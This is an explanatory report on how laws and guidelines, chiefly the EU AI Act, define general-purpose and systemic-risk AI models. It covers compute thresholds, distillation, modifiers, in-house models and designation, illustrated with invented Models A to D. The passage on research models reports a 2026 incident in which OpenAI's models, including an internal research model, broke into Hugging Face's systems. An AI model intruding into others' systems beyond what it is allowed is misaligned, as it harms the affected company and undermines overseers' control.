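# How laws and procurement rules define general-purpose AI

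## What a legal definition of general-purpose AI has to settle

General-purpose AI is AI that can carry out many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, instead of one task chosen in advance. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. A growing number of statutes, technical standards and government purchasing rules apply specifically to general-purpose AI. Some require developers to assess their models for dangerous abilities or to report serious incidents, while others set conditions on what a public agency may buy. Each needs a test for deciding which AI it covers.

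*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that when a legal test is vague, developers who cannot tell whether a rule applies to them may spend money on duties they do not have, or break the rule without meaning to. To avoid this, the drafter has to decide whether the rule covers the trained model or the product around it, which property of the model or product matters, and who determines whether it has that property. These choices all depend on how companies make and sell the technology.

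### From training run to product

General-purpose AI is built in stages, sometimes by different companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model is typically trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use to a customer.

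After pre-training comes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or suit it to a task. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of X-ray images, or reward it for answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning needs much less computation than pre-training, and a company can fine-tune a model it didn't build. A company that alters someone else's model is called a downstream modifier.

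Developers can get a capable model more cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned other models on the written-out reasoning of its R1 model, and they gained much of R1's skill in mathematics and coding. This is a problem for anyone drafting a definition, because the cost of training the student is no longer a good guide to what it can do.

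Finally, someone builds a product with the model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system because it combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers may also let others build products with their models, either by publishing the weights for download or by selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. Many products can therefore use the same model even though their makers had no part in training it.

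### Model, system and the bearer of the duty

That division of labour is why the difference between model and system matters so much in law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that duties attached to a model fall on its developer, while duties attached to a system can reach the company that integrates or deploys it. The European Union's AI Act defines both roles, and the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces its definitions. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for something other than a private purpose.

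A legal definition also has to settle where the model ends and the system begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent answer. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and that a system adds an interface and whatever else connects the model to the world. Under this definition, a small set of extra weights that a modifier trains and attaches to a frozen model is part of the model. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a product sends with each request) and any database the product consults are part of the system. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some contain trained parameters and some do not. Industry usage is also inconsistent. OpenAI called its safety document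 for GPT-3 a "model card" and switched to "system card" with GPT-4.

The distinction between a model and a service built on it can affect who is held responsible. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model. The court held them responsible because of their own actions, including their changes to the system prompt and safety settings. They have appealed. In Italy, by contrast, part of the problem was in the model itself. The data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service in 2023, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training and that was already incorporated into the model's weights. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, so the authority was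 dealing with a company that could change either. If another company had operated the service, it could have switched the product off but could not have changed the model.

### Two names for one kind of model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of raw data, without human labels), and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before use. "Foundation model" became the usual term in United States texts. State laws that use the term "frontier model" define it as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Elsewhere, people use it loosely for the most capable models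 of the moment.

The European Union adopted the term "general-purpose AI", which the Stanford group had rejected. Hardly anyone used the term "general-purpose AI systems" before work on the AI Act began, according to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023). The Act's first draft, from April 2021, relied on each system's intended purpose, so it did not fit systems without one. The member states' 2022 draft tried to fill this gap by defining general-purpose systems as those that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation or pattern detection. Uuk and colleagues objected that this definition might cover linear regression, a method of fitting a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said that their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and another 13% could not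 tell. The final Act of 2024 relies instead on the model's "significant generality".

### The tests a rule can use

Schwab and colleagues sort 52 definitions from around the world by five ways of deciding whether a rule applies: a written description, a measured threshold, the context of use, designation by an authority, and the kind of content produced. Computation and capability thresholds behave so differently that they should be treated as separate tests. Some laws also consider the developer's size, which brings the total to seven. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, provides three useful criteria for comparing these tests: when the answer becomes available, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

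A written description needs no measuring instruments and can apply from the planning stage, but its adjectives can be vague. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) says that "broad" training data is hard to define precisely, and suggests that it means data on many economically or strategically useful tasks, which would include a general crawl of the web but not weather records. The number of tasks, however, depends on how finely work is divided. O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations, divides work into 19,500 tasks or 300 activities depending on the level of detail, and the finer level lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two separate tasks. Nobody can verify the count until an authority fixes the list.

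A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can estimate this before training starts, because they have to budget for it, and there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it. Outsiders need the developer's records or the cooperation of whoever runs the data centre. People also dispute how useful the measure is, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

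Legislators could base the definition on a list of capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Such a list is closer to what worries them, and independent testers can rerun an evaluation if they have access to the model. But results arrive only after training, too late to trigger duties about how the developer trains the model, and experts do not yet agree on which evaluations to trust. Uuk and colleagues add that a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny has reason to misrepresent what its system can do.

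The type of content a product generates is the easiest property to check, because anyone with access can see whether it produces pictures, speech or text. It is also the least informative about power or generality, because a definition based on it would cover a toy image generator as well as a leading model.

Contracts and marketing document a model's intended use, and a regulator can compare that declared purpose with what customers do, but only after the model has customers. For a general model, the declared purpose may have almost no content. Letting companies classify themselves is also risky. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies classified themselves and noncompliance was widespread.

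Auditors can establish a developer's size from its accounts. California's version, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, covers developers whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. However, revenue describes the company rather than the model, and two companies of very different sizes can own equally capable models.

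Under designation, an authority decides that a named model falls under the rule, whatever its measurements. Anyone can then look up whether a model is on the list, but the authority has the difficult job of noticing the model, gathering evidence about it and defending the decision.

Many rules combine tests, and the choice between "or" and "and" changes which models they cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* shows this with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with performance similar to a 2024 model of that size, so that it would include newer models that needed less computation. The final version required 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million, so that models would no longer be covered once cheaper computing brought their cost below that amount.

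### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the rule's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have covered. The objective is essential because a definition that covers simple image generators would be over-inclusive in a rule about biological weapons but not in one about labelling synthetic pictures.

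The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that a definition that covers too much imposes compliance costs on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and blurs a category meant for exceptional cases. A definition that covers too little leaves potentially risky systems outside the rules written for them. One test can produce both errors. A rule that covers only companies with many employees may miss DeepSeek, a small company with a very influential model, and include a large industrial company that is only experimenting with the technology. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic company-size thresholds for this reason.

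Developers also react to definitions. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues therefore want a definition to be hard to circumvent, as well as clear, flexible and able to track risk. A test that sorts today's models correctly can later miss models it should cover because it is easy to get around.

### Estimating training compute: four examples

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. (The same letters sometimes refer to operations per second, a measure of hardware speed, which is a different thing.) For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

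C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting steps. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. In a mixture-of-experts model only some parts of the network work on any given token, and N then counts only these active parameters.

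Four invented systems give the rules something to sort.

| System | Description | Parameters × tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Efficient leading model; its developer has revenue above $500 million | 200 billion active × 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Model B | Small model distilled from A | 8 billion × 1.5 trillion | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Model C | Model that designs proteins | – | about 10^24 FLOP |
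| System D | Benefits-advice assistant that another company built on A | – | 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning, on top of A's training |

Model A's training compute falls between the two best-known thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in several US texts. The model is as capable as its best rivals but took less compute to train, so using compute to estimate its capability will give too low a result.

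Training model B took less than a six-hundredth of the compute used to train model A. That figure excludes the compute that A, as the teacher model, used to generate training data for B. If A generated all 1.5 trillion tokens of that data, then at two operations per active parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly eight times as much as B's own training. A legal definition has to specify whether those operations count towards B's total. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists distillation and synthetic data among the factors that complicate compute accounting.

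Model C's generality is in doubt because it does not write essays or answer questions. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structures of diverse molecules as general-purpose, because scientists can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped proteins. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests the opposite conclusion, since it treats a comparable model, one that only generates music, as having a much narrower range of uses.

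Fine-tuning System D took about one part in 48,000 of the compute used to train A, enough to run about 830 million tokens through the model. Because the fine-tuning changed the weights, D's maker has modified the model as well as built a system around it, under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. If the company had got the same behaviour from a system prompt and a database of benefit rules, it would only have built a system, even though a claimant asking about housing benefit might notice no difference.

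## The European Union's definition of a general-purpose AI model

Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's summary, the company must write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open licence are exempt from some of these duties. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Only general-purpose models can fall into this category.

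### The wording of the Act

During drafting, the EU shifted its definition from a system to a model. The member states' 2022 draft regulated the "general purpose AI system". After OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, the European Parliament proposed separate rules for the "foundation model", which it defined in June 2023 as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The final negotiations kept the Parliament's focus on the model but returned to the term "general-purpose". In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg call the late amendments prompted by ChatGPT and its competitors incomplete, and complain in particular that it remains unclear when a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of the model's provider.

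The definition is in Article 3(63). It begins with "an AI model", a term that the Act uses but doesn't define separately. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain how a model differs from a system by quoting Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. According to the recital, models are "essential components" of AI systems, and become systems once someone adds further parts such as a user interface.

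The next phrase covers models trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, but only as an example, because it begins with "including". The Parliament's version required broad training data, but under the final text a model trained in another way can still qualify. Recital 97 mentions reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as one possibility.

The core of the definition is that the model "displays significant generality" and can competently carry out a wide range of different tasks. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) calls this the decisive question. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.) The test is about what the model can do, so the purpose its developer advertises doesn't determine whether the model qualifies. "Competently" rules out a model that attempts many tasks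 and fails at most of them. The article sets no numerical threshold for "significant" generality or for how wide the range of tasks must be.

Under Recital 98, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using large-scale self-supervision. The AI Office points out that the recital does not specify how much data counts as "a large amount". Recital 99 adds that large generative models are a typical example of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

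The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which covers downloads, software libraries, physical copies and access through an API. The model must also be one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". A developer that uses its model in only one product of its own is still covered if others could have built on the model. The article ends with an exception for research and prototyping, which has become its most disputed part.

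Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. A general chatbot built on Model A fits this definition. System D is also built on Model A but only gives advice about benefits, so it is probably an ordinary AI system, provided its maker has actually confined it to that job. Even if D were a general-purpose system, that alone would not give its maker the documentation and copyright duties described above, which attach to the model.

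### The 10^23 test

Developers can't easily tell from Article 3(63) whether their models are covered, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer an "indicative criterion". A model should count as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language can be written or spoken, and text includes computer code.

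The Commission decided against a list of required capabilities because general-purpose models have too many uses for such a list to be precise. It chose compute because compute combines the number of parameters with the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The threshold is meant to match the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98. A billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula given earlier.

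An annex to the guidelines estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. The estimates range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The lowest is for a language model that has 3.8 billion parameters, well above the recital's one billion, but falls below the compute threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which put it above the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute test can therefore exclude models that the recital seems to include, and vice versa.

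For the second part of the criterion, the Commission argues that a model which generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have narrower uses, but includes those that work from text prompts because they can produce such varied pictures.

The wording of Article 3(63) remains the legal test, and the number in the criterion gives developers a starting point. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks. Exceptionally, a model can also be general-purpose without meeting the criterion, if it has significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks.

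Most of the Commission's worked examples are models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model trained on a broad range of text from the internet is likely to be general-purpose. A model trained only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, compose songs from written prompts or make sound effects. Models that play chess or simulate the weather fail the criterion because they don't produce the listed kinds of output, and they are also too narrow to be general-purpose.

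One of the examples does not quite fit the criterion. The Commission says a model that only sharpens images meets it because the model "can generate images", but the criterion covers images generated *from text*. The Commission probably carried the example over from its earlier draft, which covered any image generation. Either way, the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Model A easily meets both parts of the criterion. Model C, the protein designer, used ten times the necessary compute, about as much as the real protein model ESM3, but it generates neither language nor pictures. Among the examples, it most resembles the weather model. For C to fall within the definition, someone would have to show that it competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for including C by counting adaptable molecular models as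 general-purpose. However, C probably falls outside the definition, because its possible tasks all lie within molecular biology and the Commission's reasoning depends heavily on the breadth that comes with language.

### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The AI Office had consulted on a working draft from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, for models that could generate text or images. It presumed that models above the threshold were general-purpose and that models below it were not, unless there was evidence to the contrary in either case.

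The European Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the figure because academic groups and non-profits had trained several of the small models behind the original one purely for research, and it considered these unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The change affects Model B, which took 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That is well above the draft threshold, so B would have been presumed general-purpose under the draft, but it is below the final threshold.

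Spoken language, by contrast, now counts towards the presumption that a model is general-purpose. Under the draft, a model trained only on audio did not get this presumption and had to qualify through tests showing that it could do as much as a text model.

The AI Office also changed its treatment of code. It had listed a model trained only on code as an example of a model out of scope, reasoning that coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and state that text includes code. A large coding model therefore meets the criterion. To keep it out of scope, its developer would have to argue that writing software is narrow, which is harder if the model can write a program for almost any purpose.

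### Legal force and later amendments

The guidelines do not bind developers, but the European Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission acknowledges that each model will need its own assessment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A developer that disagrees with the guidelines can ignore them, but it would then be relying on a court to agree with it later.

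The EU has amended the Act once since then, but the definitions in Articles 3(63) and 3(66) are unchanged from 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postpones duties for high-risk systems and bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. In Article 3, it rewrites only the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions of smaller companies.

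The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That would include a chatbot from Model A's developer, but not System D, because a different company built it.

The Commission has not revised its July 2025 guidelines, although it has committed to reviewing them when experience or technology requires it and may withdraw them. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has published further answers on how it interprets the definitions and has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

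### Which computation counts

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, developers count only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", meaning the arithmetic used to adjust the model's weights. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count all 100. It also has to count the training of any existing models whose weights it merges into the new one. The developer can leave out safety testing, exploratory research that only added to its staff's knowledge, the training of a separate reward model that scores answers, and the training of a "parent"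 model used in distillation.

If Model A generated all of B's training data, that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, as calculated earlier. This is six times the 10^23 threshold, but it doesn't make B a general-purpose model. The European Commission's rules don't count this compute toward B's total because generating the data did not itself update B's weights.

| Computation | Amount (FLOP) | Counts towards 10^23 | Counts towards 10^25 |
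|---|---|---|---|
| Updating B's weights | 7.2 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| A writing B's data, kept private | 6 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| A writing B's data, if publicly accessible | 6 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Training A itself | 4.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

B's total for the first test is therefore 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission allows a 30% error in estimates, and adding 30% would still leave B just under that test's threshold. B's cumulative total, including private data, is about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The last row has the largest effect, because if developers had to count the parent's training, every student of Model A would start above the systemic-risk threshold, however small the student was.

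B may still be general-purpose. It has eight billion parameters, eight times the figure in Recital 98, and a student model trained on a strong model's answers may be good at many things. If B is general-purpose, the exception for models below the threshold applies and B is covered. But this has to be established by testing, which the criterion was supposed to spare developers, and B's own developer makes the first assessment. The criterion can give the wrong result for distilled models because much of their ability comes from computation done in someone else's training run.

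Developers can estimate training compute with the formula based on parameters and tokens, or by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. In reinforcement learning, a model may write many attempts at a problem before the training software adjusts any weights. The guidelines don't specify whether those attempts contribute "directly" to the updates, and the answer could determine whether a small model reaches the threshold.

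### Later versions from the same developer

Developers usually keep fine-tuning a model, extending its abilities and publishing new versions after they release it. The European Commission treats all these versions as the same model. The model begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to it, before or after release. A new large pre-training run begins a new model.

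The April draft treated a developer's own modification as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and applied a similar rule for systemic risk. The final guidelines instead require the developer to keep one set of documentation up to date for the whole model family and to count the compute used to train later versions toward the same cumulative total.

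This also makes it unclear whether Model B is a separate model if A's developer made both. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it reads "model" broadly. B could then be part of A's lifecycle and be covered as a version of A, regardless of B's own compute. But B has its own weights, trained from scratch on 1.5 trillion tokens, which looks more like a new pre-training run. The annex leaves both possibilities open, since it excludes the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If an unrelated company made B, the rule about a developer's own versions doesn't apply, and B is most naturally read as a separate model.

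### The one-third rule for modifiers

A company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified version. The Act allows for this but doesn't specify when it happens. According to the European Commission, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

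The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed threshold would have covered modest changes to large models while missing extensive changes to small ones.

Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. System D's fine-tuning took 10^21 FLOP, and the results are as follows.

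| Situation | Threshold (FLOP) | D's fine-tuning as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| D's maker knows A's training compute | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1/16,000 |
| It doesn't, and A has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 1/3,300 |
| It doesn't, and A has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 1/33 |

The last row is hypothetical because A is above 10^25 FLOP, but D's maker stays well below the threshold in every case. To cross the first threshold, it would have to fine-tune A on about 13 trillion tokens, a third of the number used in A's original training. D's maker is the provider of an AI system, with whatever duties the Act attaches to that system, and A's developer remains the provider of the model. If D's maker had used only a system prompt and a database, it would have used no training compute, and these roles would be the same.

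The fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule for a model like A. A modifier that knows A took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train can use almost five times as much compute as one that doesn't, so it has good reason to ask for the training figure.

D's maker could still become the provider of a general-purpose model if A's developer had supplied A outside the EU and had clearly excluded its use on the EU market. If D's maker sold its assistant in the EU anyway, the Commission would regard D's maker as the provider of the model inside the assistant. If D's maker fine-tuned A through an API, which left A's developer in control of the weights, A's developer might count as the one that modified the model.

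The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently cross the one-third threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. A company that crosses it must document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

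A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which is a problem for the rule. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model tuned on human feedback that offers harmful advice to a suicidal user because its trainers left out the warning signs, a failure that doesn't require much compute. They propose a hybrid test that combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. The result for System D might well be different under this test, because bad advice about benefits can cost a claimant money. However, a modifier would have to carry out the assessment before it knew whether it was covered.

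Under the guidelines, the legal question is whether the change is significant, and the fraction of compute used is only an indication. A modification below the one-third threshold could therefore still count. But the European Commission's summary for companies says they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small company that used less would reasonably conclude that it is not a provider. The rule is easy to apply, but it can miss a harmful modification that needed little training.

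### Research models and models kept in-house

The final clause of Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 narrows this to models whose sole purpose is research, development or prototyping, and adds that the Act applies once the model reaches the market. An experimental model that a laboratory trains, studies and deletes therefore falls outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that a company uses every day but never sells.

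In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's report found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from this incident to argue that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI that helps build its own successors, since much of that work happens inside AI companies.

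The case that the Act does not cover models used only in-house begins with its scope. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, while placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which usually involves another party.

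The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under Recital 97, a developer places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt if it is not essential for providing a product or service to others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. On this reading, the most powerful models can never qualify for the exemption.

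The 2025 guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market, including using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The list doesn't repeat the condition about systemic risk, but it isn't meant to be complete.

The main disagreement is over how much weight to give Recital 97. The Court of Justice has long held that recitals are not binding in themselves, so the recital can help to interpret "placing on the market" but can't replace it. A court could disregard the recital on this point if it thought the articles were clear, or use it to cover in-house models if it found them ambiguous. The research exclusion gives some support to the second reading, because it describes models "before" they reach the market, which fits awkwardly with a model that will never reach it.

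The European Commission's rule about later versions settles part of the dispute, if the courts accept it. Under this rule, an internal model developed from the same pre-training run as a released model counts as the same model, so it is already on the market. This reasoning does not apply to a model from a new pre-training run. The argument for covering such a model is weakest when only researchers outside the EU use it and no product depends on it.

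Model A would fall between these two cases if its developer kept it in-house and sold only Model B. Customers would not send requests to A, but B was trained on data that A generated, so the developer could hardly deny that its internal use of A was essential to a product it sells.

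## The European Union's systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who publish such a model's weights under an open licence have the same duties and lose the exemptions that other open models get.

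### The presumption at 10^25

Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such models. The Commission explains that high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard is therefore relative, so a model that meets it one year may not meet it the next.

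The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 also mentions benchmarks and other technical tools for judging capabilities, but doesn't specify which ones to use or what score is enough.

Legally, the 10^25 FLOP threshold is only evidence of capability. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the leading models meets the capability condition, so on the wording of the Act its developer should notify the European Commission. But the Commission has said in its FAQ that it doesn't expect developers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated the model. Developers therefore don't have to compare an unfinished model with their rivals' best, but a leading model trained with less compute stays outside the systemic-risk tier until the Commission notices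 and designates it.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the developer of a model above the threshold two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks start when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer knows that it will, and the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins. Model A would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 8.3 trillion of its 40 trillion training tokens, roughly a fifth of the way through. Its developer would know this from the training plan and would therefore have to notify the Commission well before that point.

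### Arguing for an exception

A developer can argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer fails to substantiate this, the model stays in the tier.

The obvious argument against classifying a model as a systemic risk is that it is less capable than its training compute suggests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes the challenge as based on the model's capabilities. A developer has a reasonable case if it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train an inefficient model and can show that the model performs well below the leading ones.

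Safeguards generally don't exempt a model from the systemic-risk tier. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may make a model acceptably safe, but in the Commission's view the model still presents systemic risk, which the filter mitigates. If safeguards did exempt a model, its developer could leave the tier because of its safety measures and would then no longer have the duty to maintain them.

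The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission is considering the developer's arguments, so a developer can't delay them by submitting arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer.

A developer that notifies the Commission before training has no benchmark results, because there is no model to test yet. The Commission partly solves this problem by saying that it may consider information submitted after the notification and may set conditions for reconsidering a decision.

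Model A used almost five times the threshold amount of compute and is as capable as its best rivals. Its developer has no plausible argument for an exception, so A is a systemic-risk model.

### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold in the consolidated text was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, so the Commission had not used this power by then.

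The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can then afford 10^25 FLOP, including some whose models are far behind the leaders. South Korea has chosen a figure ten times higher. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer match the leaders with less compute.

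If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, it would no longer presume that Model A, one of the best models available, has high-impact capabilities. If it lowered the threshold to cover other efficient models, it would also cover many ordinary ones. The Act handles these mismatches case by case. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

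### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy use;
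- the kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each kind;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't rank these criteria or say how many a model must meet. Recital 111 says the decision should be based on an "overall assessment". The European Commission has said that autonomy or access to tools can be decisive, which matters for models that act as agents.

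Only the criterion on market reach has a numerical threshold. If at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to a model, the Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market, but not that it has systemic risk. If it presumed systemic risk as well, a modest model inside a popular accounting program could end up in the same tier as Model A. The count of registered users can also understate the reach of a downloadable model, because people who download it may never register with anyone.

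A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but the request must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a systemic-risk model that its developer failed to report as required.

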